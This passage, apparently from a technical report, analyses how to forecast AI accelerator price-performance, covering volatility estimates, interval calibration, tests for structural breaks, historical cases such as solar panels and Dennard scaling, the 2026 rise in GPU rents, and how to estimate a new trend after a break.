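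The estimates from accelerators themselves need care, because new chips arrive in generations, and yearly changes overstate long-range uncertainty when progress comes in regular steps. If the best chip's price-performance stayed flat and jumped by a factor of 2.2 in alternate years, the yearly changes in its logarithm would alternate between 0 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The formula would then give a very wide five-year interval, even though anyone who knew the schedule could forecast the series almost perfectly.

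Measuring from one launch to the next avoids this problem. For each of the five steps between the six Nvidia chips in the earlier hindcast, we take the gain, subtract what the average drift would have produced in that time, and scale the remainder by the square root of the gap in years. This gives a K of 0.37. With only five steps, the 90% confidence interval for K runs from 0.24 to 0.88, which excludes the value of 0.16.

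Adding the full θ correction to a K measured this way would double-count much of the effect of one year's shock carrying over to the next, because most of these launches are about two years apart and the gaps between them already include it. Without θ, and with the larger Student multiplier for five steps (2.13), the five-year interval is 0.8 to 68, almost the same as the 0.8 to 66 derived from other technologies. The agreement is encouraging, though with so few chips it is partly luck.

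Much of that width comes from the V100's 3.5-fold gain. If we start the record at the V100, K falls to 0.27 and the drift to 0.31. The median five-year gain is then 4.8-fold, with an interval of 0.8 to 29. A forecaster who doubts that Nvidia will make another jump that large could reasonably lower the top of the range, but the bottom would hardly change.

Averaging over all chips sold causes the opposite problem, because it spreads each jump over several quarters. In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, the quarterly changes in logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.096. If quarters were independent, multiplying by the square root of 4 would give a yearly K of 0.19. But consecutive changes have a correlation of about 0.6. The yearly averages rose 23% and then 91%, which gives a K of 0.31. Two changes can't establish much, but the comparison shows how quarterly data can understate the variation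 from year to year.

Two Nvidia chips made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so a change in Nvidia's prices moves the whole industry average. This concentration weakens the case for using a lower K because the average spreads risk over many chips.

A K of about 0.3 is therefore a sensible default. Using 0.16 means assuming that accelerators will improve about as steadily as solar panels, but four times as fast.

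### Checking calibration

A forecaster can check whether intervals have the right width by measuring their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard disk failures, uses the standard definition of calibration, which is that coverage matches the intervals' stated probability. If only half the outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals, the intervals are too narrow.

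The probability integral transform is a finer check than coverage, which ignores where in the interval each outcome falls. For each forecast, it takes the probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below the actual one. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They cluster at both ends if the intervals are too narrow and in the middle if the intervals are too wide. For forecasts of price-performance, a cluster near 0% means the forecaster expected too much progress.

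Lafond and colleagues applied this check to their experience-curve forecasts for 51 technologies and found the errors compatible with their model. Even when they simulated data from a model known to be true, the errors departed slightly from an even spread if each fit used only five yearly changes. The Student distribution is only approximate with so little data, so a small deviation in a short hindcast doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong.

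The same check works on the random-walk hindcasts for Nvidia's chips. The table uses the drift known at the time of each forecast. In the middle column, K comes from the straight-line relation, which gives 0.46 in mid-2020 and 0.32 at the end of 2022.

| Forecast | Probability of a result this low, K from the relation | Same, K = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, from the A100 | 17% | 2% |
| GB200, from the A100 | 21% | 4% |
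| GB300, from the A100 | 23% | 4.6% |
| GB200, from the H100 | 49% | 48% |
| GB300, from the H100 | 54% | 59% |

A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecast. All five results fall inside it when K comes from the relation, but coverage drops to 40% when K is 0.16 because the three forecasts from the A100 miss. Those three forecasts overlap, so their misses are little more evidence than a single miss.

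The third row is the 2020 forecast that came out five times too high. With K from the relation, its 90% interval would have run from a 0.2-fold change to a 1,900-fold gain. The actual gain of 3.5-fold falls inside that interval, but so would almost any outcome. Four years of data are also barely enough for the formula, so this result is weak evidence for the method. It does show that a fivefold error was unremarkable for a forecast made from three chips. With K at 0.16, the interval would have run from a 3.7-fold to a 91-fold gain, just missing the actual gain.

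A forecaster with many past errors can set the interval directly from them instead of using a formula. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* on 14,407 monthly series, forecasting up to a year ahead. Every variant they tested beat the standard intervals on average, by up to 4.6% on a score that rewards forecasts for being narrow and close to the outcome. Five overlapping hindcasts are far too few to do this for accelerators. The nearest available substitute is to pool errors from dozens of technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did to choose θ.

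### Are such wide intervals useless?

An obvious complaint about an interval of 0.8 to 66 is that it rules out almost nothing. Among calibrated forecasts, the narrowest is the most useful. Calibration alone is not enough, because a range from zero to infinity would always contain the outcome but provide no information.

The low end of this interval, a gain of 0.8, means that a dollar would buy less computation in five years than it does now. The method gives about a 6% chance of some decline, and a decline this large is conceivable. In the earlier example of a B200's production cost, the gain was exactly 0.8 when memory prices doubled and stayed high. The high end, a 66-fold gain, is harder to believe because it requires growth of 131% a year for five years. The jump from the P100 to the V100 matched that pace, but only for 18 months. The formula treats fast and slow surprises as equally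 likely in logarithms and doesn't account for which sources of improvement are running out. A forecaster who knows which ones are can trim the upper tail, as long as they explain why.

Forecast ranges have often been too narrow. The 95% intervals in Hyndman's test missed far more than 5% of the time, the uncorrected random walk understated squared errors by half, and experts' ranges for energy costs contained the true cost less often than the models' wider ranges did. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* compares its forecasts of solar and wind investment costs with about 570 scenarios from 13 climate-economy models. For 2040, the scenarios are much less spread out than the statistical forecast. None of the solar scenarios has costs in the lowest 15% of the forecast distribution, and earlier projections from such models greatly overestimated the cost of solar power. The paper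 reports that renewable energy costs have so far usually stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method.

Accelerators are a milder warning against setting the range too narrowly. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI judged a doubling time below two years or above three implausible for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. A reader who had used that range as a forecast would have ruled out the 1.7-year doubling time that people now quote from the more recent series. The study made no forecast, however, and the two series measure different things, so Epoch AI wasn't necessarily wrong about the earlier period.

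A wide distribution can still support a decision, because most decisions depend on whether price-performance passes some threshold. Farmer and Lafond used their solar forecast in this way. They put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, which is informative even though the forecast covers a broad range of prices. These are the corresponding chances for accelerators over five years:

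| Gain in price-performance | K = 0.32 | K = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| At least twofold | 85% | 97% |
| At least fourfold | 69% | 84% |
| At least tenfold | 40% | 31% |

Under either volatility, a company can be fairly confident that price-performance will at least double, but a tenfold gain is less likely than not. The choice of volatility matters most to a company that would be ruined if price-performance failed to double, since the risk of that is 15% with the higher volatility and 3% with the lower. Such a company could sign shorter contracts or buy hardware in stages, and revise the forecast as each new generation arrives.

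## Deciding whether a trend has broken

A structural break is a lasting change in the drift or volatility of a series. When price-performance stalls for a year, a forecaster has to decide whether the old drift still applies. A forecaster who misses a break will extend a trend that has ended, but one who declares a break too readily will discard years of good data because of one bad year. The question became pressing in 2026, when rental prices rose even for GPUs released years earlier.

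### The procedure

The forecaster starts by comparing the new value with a prediction interval made before that value arrived. An interval fitted with the new value included is a weaker test, because a surprising value raises the estimated volatility and shifts the estimated drift towards it. A correctly calibrated 90% interval misses one outcome in ten on average when the trend has not changed, so someone who makes a new one-year forecast every year for ten years has a 65% chance of at least one miss.

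If the value falls outside the interval, the forecaster checks a second measure, because a break in the technology should show up in both, whereas a temporary scarcity or a flaw in the data often affects only one. For example, purchase prices may not have risen with rents, and throughput on real models may still be growing even though peak throughput per dollar has stalled.

The forecaster then looks for a mechanism that would keep progress slow from now on. A factory fire explains one expensive year, but not a slower trend over the next decade. A formal statistical test comes last because, with so few data points, it adds little to the other checks.

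### A z-score for the 2023 plateau

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series looked broken for a while, since its price-performance grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. A z-score measures such a surprise in standard errors:

z = (actual change − predicted change) / standard error

Suppose that at the start of 2023 a forecaster expected growth of 45% a year, the pace of Nvidia's best chips over the previous six and a half years. The drift is 0.37, so the predicted log gain over five quarters is 0.46. In Epoch AI's data, the average rose from 0.917 to 0.975 times the H100's 2025 level, a log gain of 0.06. With a yearly volatility of 0.3, the simple random-walk formula gives

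standard error = 0.3 × √(1.25 + 1.25²/6.5) = 0.37

z = (0.06 − 0.46) / 0.37 = −1.1

With a record this short, the edge of the 90% interval is about two standard errors from the forecast. The plateau was below the forecast but well within the interval. A forecaster who assumed a volatility of 0.16 would have got a z-score of −2.1 and wrongly concluded that the trend had broken. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025, the average rose 2.4-fold, which is 0.8 standard errors above the same trend.

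The comparison is slightly skewed because average price-performance lags behind that of the best chips. H100s and H200s rose from 48% to 70% of spending over the five quarters, so most buyers were getting the same generation at nearly the same price. Another 10% of spending in the last quarter went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Excluding the H20 raises growth between the first and last quarters of the plateau from 5% to 12% a year.

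### How long a real break can hide

A wide interval prevents false alarms but makes real breaks hard to detect. With nine years of data, an estimated drift of 0.40 and a volatility of 0.3, price-performance would typically leave the 90% interval about two and a half years after progress stopped completely. If the drift instead halved to 0.20, or 22% a year, leaving the interval would typically take more than fifty years. This is because nine years of data leave the old drift very uncertain, and 0.20 is only two standard errors below the estimate.

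For accelerators, then, the interval can help detect a collapse within a few years, but it is nearly useless for detecting a moderate slowdown, which requires other evidence.

### Formal tests on a dozen points

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest break test in 1960. It requires a suspected break date. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines to the data before and after that date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the squared errors by more than chance would.

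The plateau in Epoch AI's twelve quarters of data was an ordinary gap between chip generations, and it ended when Blackwell arrived. Yet a Chow test with a split at mid-2024 gives overwhelming evidence of a break. Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared errors in log price-performance from 0.235 to 0.028. The test statistic is 29, against a 5% threshold of about 4.5. If the test's assumptions held and there were no break, a statistic this large would occur less than once in 4,000 tries.

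The Chow test assumes that the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the data, but here the data suggested the date. It also assumes that the errors around the line are independent, but in a random walk, long runs above or below a fitted line are normal. With twelve points from a random walk with constant drift, split in the middle, a Chow test at the 5% level falsely detects a break about 40% of the time.

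Testing the changes between quarters is safer, since a random walk's changes are independent. The average quarterly change in log price-performance was 0.012 before mid-2024 and 0.145 afterwards, a difference of 3.1 standard errors. Allowing for the correlation between neighbouring changes reduces this to about 1.9 standard errors, which is not significant. But a change in pace also creates such correlation, and twelve quarters are too few to tell whether that is where it came from.

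The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test doesn't require a suspected break date. At each point, the forecaster fits the model to the earlier data, forecasts the next value and adds the error to a running total. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel while the model holds, so if the total drifts past a boundary, the model has probably stopped working. Correlated shocks cause false alarms here too, by making the total vary more. If errors are independent, four in a row that are each one standard deviation too low put the total two of its own standard deviations from zero. With the correlation of 0.45 that Farmer and Lafond's θ implies, they put it only about 1.5 from zero.

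Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method tests for several breaks at unknown dates. It tries every allowed way of dividing the series, picks the division with the smallest sum of squared errors, and adds another break only if the improvement is larger than such a search would produce by chance. This works well on long records, but twelve quarters with at least four in each segment leave little to search, since there are only five possible places for a single break and one possible pair of breaks.

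### Five explanations for an apparent break

Once a value looks wrong, the cause matters more than the test statistic, because some causes go away.

| Cause | Sign that identifies it | Likely to last? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage or margin change | The same product gets dearer with no change in its design | Usually not | Solar panels, mid-2000s |
| Change of measure | Another measure of the same thing keeps its old trend | Only in the data | Official chip price indexes |
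| Pause between generations | The best product stands still, and its successor has a credible date | No | Accelerators, 2023 to mid-2024 |
| Component floor | One part takes a growing share of cost while the others keep getting cheaper | Until that part gets cheaper or designers replace it | Onshore wind |
| Physical limit | Competing manufacturers slow down together, and engineers can name the quantity that has stopped improving | Yes, unless a new design avoids the limit | Processor clock speeds |

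These causes can overlap. If a shortage pushes up prices while a physical limit is also slowing progress, the forecaster may attribute the whole slowdown to the shortage.

### Solar panels in the silicon shortage

Solar module prices stopped falling around 2004 and stayed near $4 a watt until 2008. Subsidies in Germany and Spain had increased demand faster than suppliers could build plants to purify silicon. The spot price of purified silicon rose from around $30 a kilogram early in the decade to more than $400 in 2008.

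The stall in solar panel prices was statistically unremarkable, though it looked serious. With Farmer and Lafond's drift and volatility for solar panels and 25 years of data, four years without any fall in price give a z-score of about 1.2. This slightly understates how unusual the stall was, because the volatility estimate includes the shortage years.

The mechanism also suggested that the problem was temporary. Silicon is abundant, purification plants take a few years to build, and manufacturers kept reducing the amount of silicon in each watt of panel. When the new plants opened, silicon prices collapsed, and by about 2012 modules cost less than $1 a watt. A forecaster who had fitted a new trend starting in 2004 would have greatly overestimated later prices.

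### Breaks that lasted

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if a transistor's voltage shrinks along with its dimensions, the power used per unit of chip area stays constant. For three decades this let designers raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. This scaling stopped working around 2005 because transistors at still lower voltages would have leaked too much current when switched off.

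Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and ten years later its desktop processors ran at about 4. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, the performance of a single processor grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23% a year from 2003 to 2011. Rival manufacturers hit the same limit, and spending more didn't remove it.

After Dennard scaling ended, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, so a forecaster following transistor counts would have seen no break. Designers used the extra transistors to build more cores, which helped programs that could divide their work, and GPUs benefited more than most. The end of Dennard scaling was therefore a lasting break in one performance trend and part of the reason that another, based on parallel computing, replaced it.

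Hard disks are a harder case because a shortage hid the break. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cost fell about 45% a year. In October 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's drives, and prices jumped. Prices later returned to their pre-flood level but not to their earlier rate of decline, although buyers could reasonably have expected the old trend to resume once the factories reopened. Backblaze, a storage company that buys drives in bulk, paid about 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, a fall of roughly 15% a year.

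The slowdown had a physical cause. Manufacturers fit more data on a disk by shrinking its magnetic grains, but grains that are too small lose their magnetisation at ordinary temperatures. The industry's main way around this limit, using a laser to heat a more magnetically stable material during writing, took far longer to reach large-scale sales than manufacturers had hoped. Because the old trend was so steep and its record fairly long, the slower pace would have taken prices outside a 90% forecast interval within about two years even without the flood. Growth in data per square inch was the useful sign of a break, because it had already slowed and the flood could not explain that.

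### Did chip prices stop falling?

US official statistics seemed to show another break. The producer price index for microprocessors, which had fallen very fast in the 1990s, was barely falling by the early 2010s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) that most of the apparent slowdown came from how the index works.

The official index follows the price of each chip model over time. That works if an old chip gets cheaper when a better one arrives, as Intel's did until the mid-2000s. After that, Intel left the list prices of its older chips almost unchanged. If a $300 chip stays at $300 when a new one with twice the performance goes on sale at the same price, performance per dollar doubles, but the index records no improvement because neither chip has changed in price.

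Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated how price relates to performance across chips. Their preferred index fell by more than 40% a year after 2008, while the official index fell by less than 10% a year. Kenneth Flamm disagreed in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). He used different price data and quality adjustments and found that prices really had begun to fall more slowly, which he linked to slower declines in the cost of manufacturing transistors.

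The change in Intel's pricing makes the official index hard to defend, but it is still unclear how fast true prices fell. Flamm's mechanism is plausible, and the same chips can show quite different rates of price decline depending on how quality is defined. A mixture of mismeasurement and a real slowdown seems most likely.

Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with accelerators. The H100's price fell only about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who tracked only that chip would have missed almost all of the improvement buyers got from Blackwell.

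### The rise in rents in 2026

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), she also said that rents for the B300, the GPU in the GB300, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases.

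Other sources also show large increases, though their price levels differ. The H100 price on the trading platform Ornn rose 22% in the month to 7 September, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud provider Nebius then raised its on-demand GPU prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed rentals with advertised prices for mid-October, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives figures for late November.

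| 2026 | Kind of price per hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | |
| 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| 16 October | Completed rentals | $2.74 | | | |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 | | | |
| 28 November | Implied rental price | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

In mid-October, the median advertised H100 rent was 29% above the index of completed rentals, but that median came from only 36 listings. Joining different series is even riskier. Comparing Ornn's September figure with the October index of completed rentals suggests that H100 rents fell 16%, but the October index had risen 4.6% over the previous 30 days. These figures can't show whether the H100 cost more to rent in November than in early September. The evidence of higher rents is much stronger for the H200 and the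 Blackwell chips.

A price outside the forecast interval may mean that the trend has broken. Suppose that when the B300 launched in mid-2025, a forecaster expected the rent for its computing power to fall 33% a year, in line with the purchase-price trend. By November 2026 the rent should have been 43% below its launch level, but it was at least 60% above it. With a volatility of 0.3, that is 2.7 standard errors from the forecast. Rents are more volatile than purchase prices, though, and with a volatility of 0.5 the difference is 1.6 standard errors, which is inside the 90% interval.

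Purchase prices would be the natural second measure, but Epoch AI's series ends in 2025. Nvidia's gross margin is a partial substitute. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. That raises the ratio of price to production cost by less than 6%, far too little to explain Hopper renewals at twice the old rent. Most of the extra money from those leases seems to be going to the companies that already own the chips. A stable margin doesn't prove that purchase prices were stable, because Nvidia's production costs may have risen.

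A shortage would explain why old chips became more expensive. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were turning to the H100. Demand was also growing very fast. Kress cited data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI models, showing that it handled 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn Data (2026) adds that models anyone can download and run give older GPUs useful work. Ornn sells price data to this market, but the argument is reasonable.

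Some of the scarcity lies outside the chips. Kress named land, power and buildings as constraints, and said that Nvidia checks whether a customer's building can take delivery before shipping. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s into 2029, partly because of power constraints. A working chip in a powered building can therefore rent for a high price because such buildings are scarce.

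The memory shortage probably also plays a part. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It cost 39% more to rent than the H100 in the September figures and 133% more in the late November figures. Part of that gap may be noise, since the H200's price jumped 14.7% in the last week. But Nebius also raised its price for ordinary server memory by about 41%, twice the increase for GPUs. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

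The other explanations fit less well. If Nvidia were between generations, an H100 would keep its value for longer, but that alone wouldn't double its rent. The next generation has also arrived, and Vera Rubin earned Nvidia almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin Ultra remains scheduled for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. A change of measure can explain some of the disagreement over the H100, but not why the same provider raised all its GPU prices at once. Nothing in the rental figures suggests a physical limit.

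The 2026 rise therefore looks like the result of a shortage, with higher margins for companies that rent out chips. That judgement is fairly secure for rental prices but much less so for purchase price-performance, where the necessary data are missing.

Higher purchase prices could change the trend. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. A 15% increase, the size Bloomberg reported for servers, would undo only about four months of progress at the recent rate. Repeated increases that matched higher memory costs would be more worrying. If memory stayed expensive after suppliers opened new factories and kept taking a larger share of production costs, the shortage would have become a component floor under hardware prices.

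A long delay to Vera Rubin Ultra or Feynman would instead suggest a pause, or a limit if competitors' chips were also delayed. The 90% interval alone is unlikely to show soon whether the trend has broken. Even if Nvidia's best chip in mid-2027 offered no more computation per dollar of purchase price than the GB300 did in mid-2025, the result would fall just inside that interval.

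## Estimating the trend that follows a break

If accelerator price-performance has left its old trend, the forecaster must estimate a new growth rate from little data. With a volatility (K) of 0.32, three years of data after a break give an average drift with a standard error of 0.32/√3, or 0.185. If price-performance grew 49% a year in those three years, the 90% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 10% to 102%. Including data from before the break could narrow that range, but those data come from the old trend.

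### How much of the old record to keep

The usual solution is to fit only the data from after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this often gives worse forecasts than keeping some of the older data. For an average drift, their result reduces to

squared error = (old share × change in drift)² + K² / (years in the window)

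The old share is the fraction of the window that comes from before the break. Adding old years increases the first term, bias, and reduces the second, noise. The table applies this to three new years and nine old ones, with K at 0.32. Each entry is the typical error in the estimated drift.

| Data used | Drift unchanged | Changed by 0.1 | Changed by 0.2 | Changed by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new years only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
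| Plus the last two old years | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| All twelve years, equal weights | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All twelve years, weights falling 20% with each year of age | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A change of 0.2 is large enough to cut growth from 49% a year to 22%. Even so, with only three new years of data, using the whole record is no worse than using the new data alone. After six new years, the new data alone give a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the whole record.

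Down-weighting old data is a good compromise when the size of the break is unknown, because its error is close to the lowest in every column. Alberth got mixed results with this kind of weighting, which is a reason not to expect much more than a compromise from it.

Pesaran and Timmermann also find that a forecaster should keep more old data if volatility rose at the break, because the old observations are then less noisy than the new ones. If volatility fell, the forecaster should give the new data more weight.

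The date of the break is uncertain too. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, in series of 100 to 200 observations. When the break was large, estimating its date and discarding most earlier data usually worked well. When it was small, the best methods often averaged forecasts from windows of many lengths, without using a break date. This has much the same effect as down-weighting old observations, since the latest ones appear in every window. Their method for estimating the best number of old observations to keep generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. It requires estimates of both the size and date of the break, and both are poor. Even for large breaks at observation 75 of 100, the date estimated by the statistical test averaged observation 62. A forecaster with a dozen observations on accelerators can't expect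 to estimate the break more accurately.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts across technologies also support long windows, because their accuracy improved as the window grew to 16 yearly changes. The pattern looked similar up to 35 changes, although only five technologies had records that long. These results are averages over all starting dates, few of which came just after a break, so they support a long window as the default when a break is small or doubtful but provide little evidence about large, obvious breaks.

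### The same choice in 1980

The history of computing has breaks of both kinds. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), puts the improvement in the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten, or about 2% a year. From 1940 to 2001, growth averaged 55% a year.

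Growth varied widely around that average. AI Impacts, summarising Nordhaus's figures, reports growth below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. If the whole period averaged 55%, growth between 1940 and 1980 must have been about 43% a year. We can use these figures to test how well a forecaster in 1980 would have done with different windows of past data. At 80% a year, the actual gain over the next twenty years was about 127,000-fold.

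| Window used in 1980 | Yearly growth | Forecast gain by 2000 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1980 | Under 30% | Under 190 | More than 670 |
| 1940 to 1980 | About 43% | About 1,300 | About 95 |
| 1840 to 1980 | About 13% | About 11 | About 12,000 |

All three forecasts have large errors because none of the windows included the coming acceleration. Extending the window back to 1940 would have made the forecasts much better, but extending it further, to before the war, would have made them much worse. The wartime break was so large that earlier data were no help in forecasting. Later changes were smaller, so a window that covered both fast and slow decades gave a better estimate of how fast computing could improve. This is only one history, and the decade figures are rough, but the result is consistent with the table of errors above.

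### Pulling the estimate toward a reference class

Other technologies are another source of information. A reference class is a group of similar cases, and shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate part of the way toward the group's average. If drifts in the reference class have a standard deviation of s, and the forecaster has n years of new data, the new data get a weight of

w = s² / (s² + K²/n) = n / (n + K²/s²)

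The estimated drift is w times the new average plus (1 − w) times the reference-class average. The reference class counts as much as K²/s² years of new data. With K = 0.32 and s = 0.2, that is 2.56 years, so three years of new data get a weight w of 3/(3 + 2.56), or 54%.

Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic. These are some candidates, converted to drifts in price-performance:

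| Reference class | Drift |
|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies | 0.11 |
| The four hardware technologies among them | 0.47 |
| All computing after the Second World War | 0.44 |
| Single processors, 2003 to 2011 | 0.21 |
| Hard disks, 2009 to 2022 | 0.16 |

The first two rows describe technologies in general, and the last three describe what happened after or around a break. The last three are more relevant, but they are a small sample of famous cases, which is a poor basis for generalizing. An average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable summary, and the range within one standard deviation, 0.1 to 0.5, covers every row.

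Suppose the drift after the break averages 0.10, or growth of about 10% a year. The table shows the estimate if growth in every new year matches that pace.

| Years since the break | Weight on new data | Estimated drift | Yearly growth | Standard error of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.24 | 28% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.21 | 24% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.19 | 21% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.18 | 19% | 0.12 |
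| 5 | 66% | 0.17 | 18% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.14 | 15% | 0.09 |

Each extra year of data changes the weight less than the year before. After three years, the shrunken estimate implies a 2.6-fold gain over the following five years, compared with 1.6-fold from the new data alone. Using all 53 technologies as the reference class, with the same standard deviation, would lower the forecast to 1.7-fold, and using the four hardware technologies would raise it to 3.9-fold. A forecaster should publish the reference class with the result, because others may reasonably prefer a different one.

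The weights also assume that yearly shocks are independent. If good and bad years cluster as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63 implies, three years of data contain less information, and their weight falls from 54% to about 42%.

### Breaks can also speed progress up

Many lasting changes in a trend are speedups, though a forecaster who has just seen a trend fail will naturally think of slowdowns. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, found that five of six energy-related experience curves bent downward, meaning that cost began falling faster with each doubling of cumulative production. The five were for electronic ballasts and magnetic ballasts (which regulate the current in fluorescent lights), compact fluorescent lamps, general fluorescent lighting, and the installed price of home solar panels. A laboratory report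 of the same work, under the same title, covers eight technologies and shows the same five bends.

Wei and colleagues link each bend at least partly to government deployment programmes, such as efficiency standards and purchase incentives. That is plausible, since a standard can push a whole industry into making the better product at scale. But every technology in the laboratory report had a history of such programmes, so with no comparison group, we can't tell from the count how often curves bend without them.

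A bend can also appear when the rate of progress hasn't changed. Suppose cost has a steady drift of −0.4 and the growth of cumulative production slows from 0.6 to 0.3 a year. By Sahal's identity, the exponent doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, and the apparent learning rate rises from 37% to 60%, even though cost is falling as fast as before. If accelerator purchases slow while chips keep improving at the old pace, the experience curve for accelerators will bend downward in the same way. Before fitting a new learning rate, the forecaster should plot cost against time and check whether the bend is still there.

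### Spotting a successor before it leads

Sometimes the new trend belongs to a different technology, which is already improving while the old one still leads. The simplest forecast of when it will take over needs only the gap between the two and the difference in their drifts:

years until crossing = ln(gap) / (challenger's drift − incumbent's drift)

Solar power became cheaper than wind because its costs fell faster. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, wind was more than ten times cheaper than solar in 1980 and is now slightly more expensive on average. Investment costs fell about 12% a year for solar and 3% for wind. At those rates, a tenfold gap closes in about 24 years. Each doubling of the starting gap adds another seven years, so "more than ten times" is too vague to date the crossing, even in hindsight.

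Farmer and Lafond replace the single crossover date with a probability. They use the difference between the two technologies' forecasts to calculate the chance that one will be cheaper than the other at a given time. In their example, solar panels in 2013 cost three times as much as a hypothetical rival whose cost has no trend. The median forecasts cross after about 11 years. Making the rival's cost more volatile does not change that date, but it makes the probability rise more gradually before and after it.

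The same calculation for accelerators shows how little a crossing date can mean. Imagine a new kind of chip that offers one-fifth of the incumbent's price-performance but improves 82% a year, a drift of 0.6, against the incumbent's 49%. The expected crossing is eight years away. We can take volatilities from Farmer and Lafond's straight-line relation, 0.48 for the challenger and 0.32 for the incumbent, and assume five years of data on the first and nine on the second. Leaving out correlation between years, the chances that the challenger is ahead are:

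| Years from now | Chance that the challenger leads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |

The probability that the challenger leads never rises above 80%, because five years of volatile data are too few to establish that it is improving faster. But it has a one-in-ten chance of leading within two years, which a buyer signing a long contract shouldn't ignore. If both chips come from the same factories and use the same memory, they will share many shocks, and the outcome will be somewhat more predictable than these probabilities imply.

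Young technologies rarely have even five years of price data. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates improvement rates from patents instead. It sorts about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies, using the overlap between the US and international classification systems. It then calculates the centrality of each technology's patents, which is how often they lie on the citation paths that connect other patents. For 30 technologies with measured performance, it fits the logarithm of the improvement rate to this centrality, then uses the fitted equation to estimate rates for the rest.

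The average technology improves by 19% a year, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and more than four-fifths improve by less than 25%. Semiconductor devices improve by 42.6% and solid-state memories by 41.2%. Because Singh and colleagues define their rates as exponents, 42.6% is a drift of 0.43, close to the 0.40 for Nvidia's best chips. The number of patents is a poor predictor of how fast a technology improves, so the most heavily researched challenger isn't necessarily the fastest-improving one.

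*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) reports that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. The standard deviation of the remaining error is therefore still 60% of that of the rates themselves. The patent data also end in 2015, and the category for semiconductor devices covers far more than AI chips. The method is most useful for supplying a reference class for a new technology, which a few years of actual prices should then start to replace.

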